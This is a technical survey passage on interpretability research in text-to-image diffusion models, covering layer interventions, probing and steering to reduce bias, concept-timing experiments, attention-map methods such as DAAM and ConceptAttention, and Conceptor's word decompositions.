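In their 2024 study, Basu and colleagues therefore tried another method, called prompt injection. Every cross-attention layer normally receives the same prompt vectors. The researchers instead gave a few adjacent layers the vectors for "a house in the style of a painting" and the rest the vectors for "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the picture no longer looks like a Van Gogh, those few layers control the style.

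Only adjacent layers were candidates because the full search is too large. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, so there are about 12 million ways to choose five of them but only 66 runs of five in a row. The search found small controlling groups in most models:

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts (e.g. who is president) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2 layers from layer 8 | 2 layers from layer 6 | 2 layers from layer 6 |
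| SDXL | 3 layers from layer 45 | 5 layers from layer 15 | 3 layers from layer 45 |

Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures from before and after injection, and in 92.6% of their judgements they confirmed that the attribute had changed. DeepFloyd was again the exception, because its controlling layers depended on the prompt. They started at layer 6 for a prompt about the British monarch and at layer 12 for one about the US president.

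One study found that cross-attention layers mostly don't matter, and the next found that a handful of them control style. Both results can be true because the studies used different tests. Patching tests whether restoring one layer brings an attribute back when the rest of the run is corrupted. Injection tests whether the attribute survives when a few layers stop receiving it. If a style needs two or three layers together, restoring one at a time won't bring it back, but cutting them all off will remove it.

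The choice of intervention therefore affects where a concept appears to be located. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that runs many of these interventions through one interface, which makes them easier to compare.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What a changed picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copies a component's activations from another run | Those activations are enough to alter the attribute |
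| Prompt injection | Gives selected layers a different prompt | The attribute depends on the text those layers receive |
| Ablation | Scales down, zeroes or corrupts a component | The attribute depends on the component |
| Steering | Adds a direction to the activations | The attribute responds to that direction at that place |

Ablation can show that an image position with unusually large activations matters less than it appears to. In one block of FLUX.1, a few of the 4,096 image positions have activations about a hundred times larger than the median. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that removing the block's contribution at one such position had no visible effect, while removing it at all positions removed the concept.

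A DreamReader demonstration also suggests that the best place to intervene can vary by prompt. Prakash and colleagues trained a small intervention to add spectacles to SDXL-Turbo's pictures. For Simba, the cartoon lion, it worked in the encoder half of the U-Net, and for Jack Sparrow it worked best in the decoder half. Each is a single example, but both fit the DeepFloyd result.

### Probing for choices the prompt left open

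Prompt injection can't show how a model makes an implicit choice, because it supplies the answer. Injecting "a photo of a woman" shows which layers respond to the word "woman", whereas the model normally has to settle the matter without that word. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, tried to avoid this problem by letting Stable Diffusion 1.5 choose for itself and looking for signs of the choice afterwards:

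1. They generated pictures from general prompts such as "a photo of a person", saving the activations of each attention layer at each denoising step.
2. A classifier labelled each finished picture, for example as a man or a woman.
3. They averaged each layer's activations over all positions and trained a linear probe to predict the label, with a separate probe for every layer and step.
4. They ranked the layers by the accuracy of their probes and kept the best two to four for steering.

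The researchers had to make exceptions to the first rule for rare outcomes. The model drew so few old people that they added prompts with hints such as "a person with gray hair".

To steer, they used the probe's own weights. If $\hat{w}_{l,t}$ is the weight vector of the probe for layer $l$ at step $t$, then

$$s_{l,t} = \frac{\hat{w}_{l,t}}{\lVert \hat{w}_{l,t} \rVert_2}, \qquad H'_{l,t} = H_{l,t} + \alpha\, s_{l,t}.$$

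Here $H_{l,t}$ is the layer's activations, $s_{l,t}$ is the direction that best separates the two outcomes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The sign of $\alpha$ determines which outcome the steering pushes towards. Zaleska and colleagues used strengths of 8 to 15 and began steering only after the first 15 steps, when the probes had become reasonably accurate. Starting late also kept more of the original composition.

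The best layers for gender were the bottleneck and the three self-attention layers in the decoder stage with a 16×16 grid. Zhan and colleagues found depth and shadows easiest to read in the same decoder stage.

Choosing layers this way does help. On SDXL, the prompt "a photo of the USA president" usually gives Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden, and Zaleska and colleagues steered 100 such pictures towards Obama:

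| Self-attention layers steered | Pictures that showed Obama | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Steering every layer worked slightly more often but changed much more of the picture. The method also worked on FLUX, where steering ten layers raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, and steering in the opposite direction raised the share of men from 39% to 95%.

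### Self-attention or cross-attention?

The main finding of the study is that probes on self-attention layers predicted implicit choices better than probes on cross-attention layers. Steering gave the same ranking. In the same blocks, steering after self-attention reduced the gender imbalance from 0.564 to 0.085, and steering after cross-attention only to 0.365. (These are values of Fairness Discrepancy, where 0 is an even split.)

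Zaleska and colleagues suggest that self-attention makes the choice by bringing separate random cues into agreement. Noise in one part of the latent may favour long hair and noise in another a beard, and self-attention lets these parts influence each other until they form one coherent person. This explanation is plausible and fits the fact that the prompt doesn't specify gender in these runs.

But the comparison inherently favoured self-attention. When the prompt is fixed, the value vectors in a cross-attention layer are the same in every run, and only the attention weights vary with the image. A self-attention layer computes both from the image, so its output can reflect much more of the difference between images.

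The steering result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Within a block, both layers add their output to the same running activations $h$:

$$h_1 = h + \text{Self}(h), \qquad h_2 = h_1 + \text{Cross}(h_1, \text{prompt}).$$

Adding $\alpha s$ to the output of self-attention changes $h_1$, and the addition carries through to $h_2$. Adding it to the output of cross-attention changes $h_2$ directly. For the same $s$, the results differ only in how cross-attention responds to the altered $h_1$. So the gap between 0.085 and 0.365 probably arose because probing self-attention gave better directions. That supports the claim that the self-attention layers contain a cleaner signal, but it doesn't show that those layers produced it.

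The distinction is also less clear in newer models with joint attention. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) splits the joint attention map into four parts and treats the part where image tokens attend to text tokens as the counterpart of cross-attention. Zaleska and colleagues steered the image part of whole blocks in FLUX, so their success doesn't show which kind of exchange mattered.

### Are natural choices different from forced ones?

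Zaleska and colleagues also tested whether the network represents a man the same way when he appears by chance as when the prompt specifies one. They trained probes to tell whether activations came from a run of "a photo of a man" or from a run of "a photo of a person" that happened to produce a man. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Explicit prompt | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| "a photo of a man" | 62.1% |
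| "a photo of a woman" | 70.5% |
| "a photo of an older person" | 68.6% |
| "a photo of a younger person" | 88.9% |
| "a photo of a dark hair person" | 88.6% |
| "a photo of a sad person" | 56.8% |

They conclude that the model uses different internal mechanisms for the two cases. I doubt the result supports this. The network received different text in the two sets of runs, so I would expect the activations to differ somewhat even if the same mechanism handled both. The pictures may also differ. A prompt for a younger person could produce children, while the people the classifier calls young in ordinary runs may be closer to the boundary between young and adult.

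However, another of their experiments suggests that the mechanisms are not very different, because steering directions learned from explicit prompts balanced gender about as well as those learned from general prompts (discrepancies of 0.087 and 0.089, respectively). The directions learned from general prompts preserved more of the original picture (a similarity of 0.883 compared with 0.850), which is a practical reason to prefer them.

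### How well does steering reduce bias?

Reducing social bias is the main practical test for these methods. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) set up the comparison with four occupations (doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist) and 500 pictures per occupation for each method. Zaleska and colleagues reused those results and added their own. The table shows the average Fairness Discrepancy.

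| Method, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering selected layers (Zaleska and colleagues) | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 |
| Fine-tuning selected layers (Zaleska and colleagues) | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| DiffLens (Shi and colleagues) | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Latent Direction (earlier steering method) | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
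| Earlier fine-tuning method | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |

This version of the measure takes the Euclidean distance over all classes, so for two genders it is $\sqrt{2}$ times the gap from 50%. The original 0.564 corresponds to a 90–10 split, 0.087 to about 56–44, and 0.046 to about 53–47.

DiffLens has the lowest, and so best, values for gender and age but does poorly on race, where Latent Direction is best. Steering selected layers is in between on all three. With 500 pictures per occupation, the difference between 0.046 and 0.087 is less than two standard errors, so the order of the top methods for gender is uncertain.

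The poor result for fine-tuning selected layers is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, because the earlier method reached 0.050 for gender. But it reduced image quality. Its Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated pictures are from real photographs, rose from 120 to 161, compared with 122 for steering and 113 for DiffLens. Fine-tuning self-attention layers wasn't clearly better than fine-tuning cross-attention layers. In Zaleska and colleagues' tests, it gave a lower discrepancy for gender (0.463 against 0.535) but a higher one for age and race.

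DiffLens works at the U-Net's bottleneck. Shi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 5,120 features there. To find the features behind a bias, they trained a classifier $F$ to predict, say, gender from the bottleneck, and gave each feature $s_i$ a score:

$$S_i = (s_i - s'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + u(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\, du.$$

The score adds up how much feature $i$ changes the classifier's prediction as the features move gradually from a baseline $s'$ to their actual values $s$. Shi and colleagues then strengthened or weakened the highest-scoring features during generation.

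An experiment on a face generator without text prompts shows that it matters both to use the autoencoder's features and to choose them by their scores. The original gender discrepancy was 0.226. Changing features chosen by their scores reduced it to 0.002, while changing individual neurons chosen by their scores reduced it only to 0.072. Changing the most active features raised it to 0.303, so a feature's activity is evidently a poor guide to whether it affects gender.

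Shi and colleagues found features including short hair, moustaches and a sideways pose. The pose affected both age and gender. Gender in these pictures may therefore be several visual choices that tend to occur together rather than a single decision.

Low discrepancies also need careful interpretation because both methods choose the outcome at random from outside the model. For gender, Zaleska and colleagues push each batch of pictures towards women or men with equal probability. If a push towards women succeeds with probability $a$ and a push towards men with probability $b$, the share of women is

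$$\frac{a + (1 - b)}{2},$$

which is one half whenever $a = b$. The balance comes from the coin toss, and the score measures how evenly the model responds to the two pushes. It doesn't mean that the model has lost its own preference, which would return as soon as the steering stopped.

### Does a readable layer make the decision?

A probe shows where a choice is easy to read, which can be well after the network has made it. If an early layer determines that the person will be a woman, later layers will contain this information too, perhaps in a more readable form. The coarse grid at the bottleneck may also make global properties easier to read, especially from an average over all positions.

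Successful steering also shows that the attribute still responds to changes at that layer. But steering can override a choice that the model had already made elsewhere, so it doesn't show that the model makes the choice at that layer.

Patching could give a more direct test. A researcher could take two runs of "a photo of a person", one that produces a woman and one that produces a man, and copy a single layer's activations from the first into the second. If this changed the gender and copying from earlier layers didn't, there would be much stronger evidence that the model decides gender at that layer. But the copied activations also carry the pose, clothes and background. *ActErase* (2026) notes that patching whole feature maps often disrupts unrelated content, and limits its patches to the regions where a concept appears. This works less well for gender, which affects the whole person,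 so the researcher would probably have to copy only the component along the gender direction.

The evidence so far shows that a few layers are good places to read and change implicit choices, but not that the model makes those choices there. Yamamoto and colleagues also use prompts that leave attributes open, but they interpret the activations in natural language, as discussed below.

### When is it too late to add a concept?

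Timing is easier to test, because anyone who can run a model step by step can change the prompt partway through. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) start with a base prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step, and let the model finish. They then use a vision-language model to check whether the person in the picture is old. They repeat the procedure for every possible switching step.

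The share of successes over 100 random seeds is the Concept Insertion Success, $C(\tau)$, where $\tau$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture). The crossing time

$$\tau_{50} = \min\{\tau : C(\tau) \ge 0.5\}$$

marks the last moment at which the switch still works half the time, so a larger value means that the model locks the concept out earlier. Sammani and colleagues first discard seeds that already show the concept under the base prompt, since those would count as successes whatever happened at the switch.

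Researchers tested about 800 combinations of concept and setting on five models, adding the concept to the prompt partway through generation. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added early. Gender and age could be added until around the middle, and accessories such as glasses usually even later. In SDXL, an accessory appeared 70% of the time when it was added 47% of the way through, and half the time when it was added 59% of the way through.

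Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which use rectified flow, generally locked concepts out earlier and more abruptly than Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and PixArt-α. For accessories, Stable Diffusion 3.5 reached the 50% point after 47% of the generation process, compared with 54% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. These comparisons are approximate because the models follow different noise schedules, so the picture can be clearer in one model than in another at the same stage.

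How late the switch could come also depended on the setting. The model could add a baby to a playground later than to a bus stop, and medical scrubs to a hospital later than to a street. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, required an early switch. One explanation is that an unusual addition requires the model to change more of the picture, which it can't do once the layout is fixed.

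The curves stayed similar when Sammani and colleagues reworded the prompts or used other vision-language models as judges. They are also useful for editing, since switching the prompt at the 50% point preserved the original picture and matched the requested change better than an established editing method did.

However, the crossing time measures how late a new prompt can still override the picture, not when the model makes a choice. A face that clearly has no glasses at the halfway point can still gain a pair afterwards. Similarly, the probes could already predict gender when the steering began, but the steering still changed it.

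Reversing the switch tests more directly when the model decides what the prompt leaves open. Sammani and colleagues also started with the prompt for an old person and later removed the word "old". Removal stopped working considerably earlier than insertion did. The base prompt doesn't ask for a young person, so nothing pushes the model to undo an early choice. The researchers treat the removal results as less reliable, partly because outcomes varied with the pair of prompts.

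*How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports a similar pattern without changing the prompt. It describes adding fresh noise during different parts of generation in models trained on biased data, including pictures of digits on coloured backgrounds. At the highest noise levels, this barely changed the mix of colours, presumably because the colour wasn't yet fixed. At the lowest levels, the digit and colour were already in place. Only noise added at intermediate levels had a significant effect, which suggests that the colour becomes fixed at those levels.

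### Choices that follow from an explicit one

A prompt that specifies gender still leaves the pose, gaze and activity to the model. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures of men and women in the same occupation, made from the same starting noise. The men tended to be doing the job, and the women posing for the camera. Counting men and women would not reveal this bias, because the model draws the requested gender almost every time.

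The layout behind these differences formed in the first denoising steps. (Researchers using sparse autoencoders have found signs of the layout at the first step, as discussed later.) Beginning with one gender, so that everyone gets the same layout, and then switching to the requested one was an unreliable remedy. The pictures tended to keep the first gender, and in the worst case only half showed the requested one. Removing a concept was similarly difficult in the previous experiments.

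Chakraborty and colleagues instead follow the average of the two predictions for the first $K$ steps:

$$v_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(x_i, \text{man}) + v(x_i, \text{woman})\big] & i \le K, \\ v(x_i, \text{requested gender}) & i > K. \end{cases}$$

Here $x_i$ is the latent at step $i$, and each $v$ is the network's prediction for the full prompt with that gender word in it. The average lets a shared layout form without committing the picture to either gender. $K$ is chosen by testing how late the switch can happen before too many pictures lose the requested gender.

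On four models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, this method, which changes only the early steps, removed 79% to 97% of the measured difference in pose, gaze and activity. At least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender, and generation took about 1.2 times as much computation. The result is good evidence that the model settles these implicit choices early, though it doesn't identify the layers involved.

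## Which words and associations does the model use to build an image?

Researchers can study which parts of an image each word in the prompt affected, usually with cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each image position draws on each word. They can also look for the associations behind a word, such as the particular presidents a model combines when it draws "a president". Both methods produce explanations that are easy to read, but showing that the model works that way requires separate evidence.

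### How to compute an attention map

A simplified example uses the prompt "lighthouse at dusk" and two image positions, one on the tower and one in the sky. Queries and keys have only four numbers each here (real ones are longer). The tower's query is (2, 0, 1, 1) and the sky's is (0, 2, 1, 1). The layer multiplies each query with each key number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by $\sqrt{4} = 2$. The softmax then turns each position's scores into weights.

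| Word | Key | Score, tower | Weight, tower | Score, sky | Weight, sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.09 |
| at | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| dusk | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.67 |

The map for "lighthouse" is its row of weights, 0.67 on the tower and 0.09 in the sky. A real map has one weight for every position on the grid.

The weights at each position add up to one, so a word's weight also depends on the other words. Without "at", the weight of "lighthouse" on the tower would rise from 0.67 to 0.88, even though the key for "lighthouse" and the tower's query would not change.

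The map also leaves out the value vectors, which contain what the position receives. The tower gets 0.67 times the value vector for "lighthouse", plus 0.09 times the one for "dusk", and so on. If the vector for "dusk" were ten times as long as the one for "lighthouse", "dusk" would contribute more to the tower. Bae, Jo and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, analysed the matrices that produce these values and write them into the image. They found that concepts occupy a small number of directions in these matrices, and heat maps don't show those directions.

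### DAAM: one heat map per word

Every cross-attention head produces its own map at each step. Stable Diffusion v1 has 128 of these heads, so a 30-step run produces 3,840 maps for every word. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, introduced a simple way to combine them. DAAM enlarges every map to the size of the picture and adds them all up:

$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{i,j,h} \tilde{F}^{(i)}_{t_j,k,h}[x,y],$$

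where $\tilde{F}$ is the enlarged map for word $k$ in layer $i$, step $t_j$ and head $h$. To get a definite outline, they kept the positions whose total was at least 40% of the map's maximum (they also tried 30% and 50%).

They traced the objects by hand in 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.0 had made from ordinary captions, then tested the outlines against these tracings. The score is the mean intersection over union (IoU), the area that two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. In the earlier example, the probe marks 120 positions for a lighthouse that covers 100, and 90 of them are correct, so the IoU is 90/130, or 0.69. The table gives IoU as a percentage.

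| Method | Trained on labelled outlines | 80 common object classes | All nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | yes | 84.0 | 32.5 |
| CLIPSeg | yes | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| DAAM | no | 64.8 | 60.7 |
| STEGO | no | 35.8 | 53.6 |
| Marking the whole picture | no | 20.4 | 21.1 |

DAAM did well for a method with no training of its own, although its access to the prompt gave it an advantage over STEGO. Human raters also judged maps for other parts of speech, rating those for verbs and adjectives about "good" and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". Tang and colleagues say they wanted to show that the maps were plausible, which is a weaker claim than that the maps explain how the model made the picture.

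The maps helped to diagnose failures. For prompts with two similar things, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", the model drew both 52% of the time, compared with 61% for unrelated pairs. At most 36% of the pictures were correct when the two words' maps overlapped heavily, compared with at least 72% when they overlapped little. The overlap could cause the failure or result from it, since both words' maps would fall on the same animal if the picture contained only one.

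Adjectives often affected far more of the image than the objects they described. For "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the attention map for "rusty" covered much of the picture. When Tang and colleagues replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" while forcing the model to keep the original attention maps, the shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. The new word must have acted through the value vectors, since the attention weights were the same in all these runs.

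DAAM is still widely used, but it treats all heads alike, and different heads can respond to different meanings of the same word. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt about "a mouse and other office objects", for which Stable Diffusion v1.4 drew both an animal and a computer mouse. Heads associated with animals highlighted the animal, while heads associated with electronics highlighted the computer mouse. On 100 pictures of animals, averaging the 30 most relevant heads raised the IoU from DAAM's 75.4% to 77.7%. The gain is fragile, because the best result with 20 heads was 74.4%, below DAAM's score, and the researchers used the same pictures to choose the number of heads.

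### Maps for words that are not in the prompt

DAAM only produces maps for words in the prompt. *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models* (Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit for U-Nets. The method compares image queries from the original run with keys computed from a second text, which can contain any word and doesn't affect the picture. *BiasMap* (2025) uses such maps to study social biases, which often involve attributes that the prompt doesn't mention.

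This doesn't carry over to diffusion transformers with joint attention, where the text vectors change from block to block. A new word's vector straight from the text encoder wouldn't match what the later blocks expect, and adding the word to the prompt would change the picture. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, solved this with an extra set of tokens that can read from the image but can't write to it:

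1. They pass each word of interest, such as "dragon" or "sky", through the text encoder to get a concept token.
2. In each joint-attention block, the concept tokens draw information from the image tokens and from one another, using the weights that the model normally applies to text. The image and prompt tokens ignore them, so the picture stays the same.
3. The block updates the concept tokens as it would update the prompt tokens, which keeps them in a form the next block can use.
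4. The map comes from comparing the attention layer's outputs for the image, $o_x$, with its outputs for the concepts, $o_c$:

$$\phi(o_x, o_c) = \text{softmax}(o_x o_c^{\top}).$$

The softmax runs over the concepts, so each image position divides its weight among the words the researcher supplied. The final result is the average of the maps over several blocks.

Helbling and colleagues tested this on real photographs by adding noise to them and passing them through FLUX.1 schnell. The scores are again IoU in percent.

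| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 schnell | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Ordinary attention maps | FLUX.1 schnell | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| Self-attention maps | DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |

Most of the improvement over ordinary attention maps seems to come from comparing outputs instead of queries and keys. The exchange between concept tokens also matters, because without it the score on ImageNet-Segmentation fell from 71.0 to 62.0. On that dataset, where most pictures have one central object, DINO scored nearly as well as the full method without receiving any words. The method's advantage is clearer when a picture contains several kinds of object.

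In the tests with one object, the researchers supplied the method with the name of the object in the picture and a few background words as alternatives. The method had to find a dog, for example, but didn't have to work out that the picture showed one.

The maps also measure something different from DAAM's. The concept tokens can't influence the image, so a bright region for "dragon" shows that the model's activations there resemble its representation of dragons, not that any word in the prompt put a dragon there. The method is therefore well suited to finding things the prompt left out, but not to explaining why they appeared.

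Some blocks match words to regions of the picture better than others. *Seg4Diff* (2025) identifies one block in a diffusion transformer that consistently matches words to coherent regions.

### Does the model need the words it attends to?

An attention map shows where information could flow from the prompt to the image. Removing a word from the prompt is one way to test whether that information matters. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) removed one word at a time from prompts for Stable Diffusion and regenerated each image with the same seed. For each attention head, they compared how much the tokens contributed before and after the removal, and turned the difference into a "spike score". The changes were systematic, with different heads specializing in different parts of the prompt and at different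 denoising steps.

Such a test can show that a word affects the picture, which a map alone can't do, but it provides less evidence about how the effect arises. Removing a word also changes the vectors that the text encoder computes for later words and raises the weights of the remaining words, as in the lighthouse example. A head may therefore get a high spike score because it responds to changes elsewhere. To show that the head itself matters, a researcher would have to keep the prompt unchanged and block that head.

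*Follow the Flow* (2025) avoids part of this problem by letting the text encoder process the full prompt, then masking every token except those that represent the meaning of each item in the prompt. With the masking, 98% of the pictures that had matched their prompts still did, and the overall failure rate fell from 16.5% to 13%. Many of the tokens available to the image network are evidently unnecessary, and some seem to make failures more likely.

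Even the positions that receive the most attention can be unnecessary for matching an image to its prompt. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) identified the position that received the most attention from each head at each step of Stable Diffusion 3, then blocked all attention to it. In layer 12, these positions had received 9.5% of the attention on average. Across 553 prompts, the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, changed by −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to +0.0007).

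Blocking these positions changed the pictures about six times as much as blocking the same number of random positions, but it didn't alter their measured match to the prompt. Wu and Summa blocked the positions in at most three layers, so the other layers may have made up for the loss. They also didn't determine whether the positions belonged to meaningful words or to padding.

Qwen-Image, a newer model, shows a mismatch between the attention text tokens receive and their effect on the image. It uses a vision-language model as its text encoder and wraps each prompt in a fixed chat template. Five template tokens, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply, reach the image network along with the prompt. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on short prompts, these five tokens received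 76% of the attention from image positions to text.

The template tokens contain almost no information about the prompt when they enter the network. Replacing them with an average over 100 other prompts usually left the picture nearly unchanged. To find out what happens to them inside the network, Li and colleagues ran "An apple" and "A banana" and copied attention heads from the banana run into the apple run. When they started with the heads that attended least to the prompt, the apple became a banana after about 18% of the 1,440 heads. When they started with the heads that attended most to the prompt, the picture drifted towards the generic portrait that the model draws for an empty prompt. This suggests that the heads that attend most to the prompt don't carry the object's identity.

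Li and colleagues then blocked particular routes within the network. The apple still appeared when the template tokens couldn't read from the prompt, but it disappeared within the first two blocks when they couldn't read from the image. Li and colleagues infer that the prompt shapes the image in the first block, the template tokens pick up the object's identity from the image in the second, and later blocks get it from the template tokens. A heat map for "apple" averaged over all 60 blocks would mostly record attention that has little effect on which object appears.

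The blocking experiment is better evidence for this route than the copying experiment. In many of the heads that attend least to the prompt, image positions attend to one another, so copying these heads also copies information about the banana's appearance. These tests used a distilled version of the model with a single denoising step, which may not behave like a full run.

In a pruning test on the ordinary multi-step model, removing the 288 heads that attended most to the prompt lowered accuracy on the GenEval benchmark only from 76.1% to 75.5%, while removing 288 random heads lowered it to 51.3%. However, the pruning began after the first fifth of the steps, so the test doesn't show that the model could do without these heads from the start.

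In some models, attention maps identify the heads that matter. In the small transformers that Wang and colleagues trained on coloured shapes, one head matched relation words to positions, and a second matched positions to the names of shapes. Blocking the second head's attention to those names reduced the share of correct shapes from 90% to 76%, while blocking other heads had little effect. The first head seems to mark a region, and the second then reads the shape's name at the marked positions. Inserting the first head's mark by hand was enough to make the second head attend to the word "square". Attention maps are therefore a reasonable way to find candidate heads, provided that researchers then test them by blocking or altering the connection.

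### Rewriting a concept as a sum of other words

A heat map shows which parts of an image a word affects, but not what the model associates with the word. In *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) tried to express a concept in terms of other words. They objected that earlier studies of bias and memorization had examined only the output images, which was slow, required access to the data and left the model's internal representations unexplored.

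Their method, Conceptor, starts with 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 has generated for a concept such as "a president". It then looks for a weighted sum of vocabulary words that can stand in for the concept:

$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0.$$

Each $w_i$ is a vocabulary token's input vector to the text encoder, and $n$ is 50. A small neural network $f$ maps each word's vector to a coefficient, $\alpha_i = f(w_i)$, so words with similar vectors tend to get similar coefficients.

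To train $f$, Chefer and colleagues add noise to the 100 pictures and ask the frozen image model to predict it. In place of "president", the prompt contains $w^*_N$, the weighted sum over all the candidate words. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(w^*_N)) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(w^*, w^*_N)\big),$$

where $c(w^*_N)$ is the encoded prompt and $\lambda$ is 0.001. The first term is the usual training loss for a diffusion model, and it rewards sums that help the model reconstruct the pictures. The second rewards solutions in which the 50 words with the largest coefficients account for nearly the whole sum.

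For "president", the leading words included Obama, Trump, Biden, Nixon and Lincoln. Chefer and colleagues conclude that the model represents some concepts mainly through well-known examples. Without the names, the sum reproduced the original pictures much less well. In one picture, lowering the coefficient for "Trump" made the president look more like Obama.

They can also find which words matter for a single picture. They remove one word at a time from the sum, regenerate the picture with the same seed, and leave the word out permanently if CLIP scores the new picture as nearly identical to the old one. For one picture of a snake, only "twisted" and "gecko" remained.

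Of 100 pictures of "a painter" analyzed this way, 67 had at least one famous artist's name among the remaining words, although the prompt named nobody. Removing the artists' names changed the painting in the picture or made it disappear.

Some decompositions suggest social biases. The words for "secretary" included "wife", "girl" and "ladies", and those for "opera singer" included "obese" and "overweight". Reducing the coefficients of such words made the example pictures more varied. The lists don't show how common a bias is, though. Measuring that still requires generating pictures and counting, as in the output-based studies of gender.

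### Would other words fit just as well?

Conceptor's sums reproduce the model's pictures closely. Over 188 concepts, the Fréchet Inception Distance between the reproduced and original pictures was 9.8 (lower is closer), compared with 18.2 for the best alternative method and 7.1 between two sets of the model's own pictures. But the model may use a different sum, or no sum at all, to make its pictures. It normally receives a single vector for "president", and "Obama" isn't literally part of that vector.

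Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that many combinations of words give the same $w^*$. They restrict the vocabulary to the 5,000 words most similar to the average picture, as measured by CLIP. Each word vector in Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 1,024 numbers, so if coefficients could be negative, there would be at least $5{,}000 - 1{,}024 = 3{,}976$ independent ways to change them without changing the sum. Limiting the final list to 50 words rules out most of these exact alternatives, but a different set of 50 might still fit almost as well.

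To check for stability, they repeated the procedure with new pictures and new starting weights for $f$.

| Words compared | Shared between runs, concrete concepts | Shared between runs, abstract concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 80.3% | 72.0% |
| Top 25 | 70.7% | 63.8% |
| All 50 | 57.9% | 51.3% |

The leading words are fairly reproducible across runs. But every run used the same kind of network, the same word vectors and the same CLIP filter, which could bias the results toward the same words. When the researchers learned the coefficients directly instead of through $f$, the reconstructions were clearly worse, so the solution depends a good deal on the search method.

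Another of their results counts against reading the sum as the model's own definition of a word. When they added fresh noise to new pictures of a concept, $w^*$ helped the model remove the noise better than the original word did. They take this as a sign that the sum captures more of what the pictures show than the word does. It also means that $w^*$ and "president" affect the model differently, and that the sum describes the pictures at least as much as it describes the word.

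The removal tests have a similar limitation. They show that a name matters within the fitted sum, but not that the model uses that name when it processes the original prompt. The results can also depend on the order of removal. If "Monet" and "Impressionism" both support the same style, the procedure may discard whichever it tests first and keep the other.

Conceptor doesn't read hidden activations during a normal run, despite the complaint about relying on outputs. It needs the model's weights to fit the words, but it fits them to generated pictures and evaluates them mostly by comparing pictures. Its boldest claims concern associations that people can't see in the images, such as "jews" appearing among the words for "journalist". These claims are also the hardest to confirm, because neither the pictures nor the reconstruction score can show whether a word is a real association or merely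 helped the sum to fit.

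## Can a model's concepts be found without naming them in advance?

A linear probe can find only what a researcher has thought to label. Chen and colleagues looked for depth and found it, but their probes could not have revealed that a layer also represented animal fur, for example. Attention maps also start from words that someone supplies, and Conceptor from a named concept. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead split activations into recurring parts without using labels, and people or other models then try to work out what each part represents.

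### Why single neurons mix several concepts

Single neurons, the individual numbers inside a layer, are the most obvious parts to examine, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction (a particular combination of neurons) instead of its own neuron.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent towers, sea and fog. It could use the direction (1, 0) for towers, (0, 1) for sea and (−0.6, −0.8) for fog. The activation (−1.2, −1.6) then means fog at strength 2, because it is twice the fog direction. The first neuron's activation rises with towers and falls with fog, so that single neuron responds to both.

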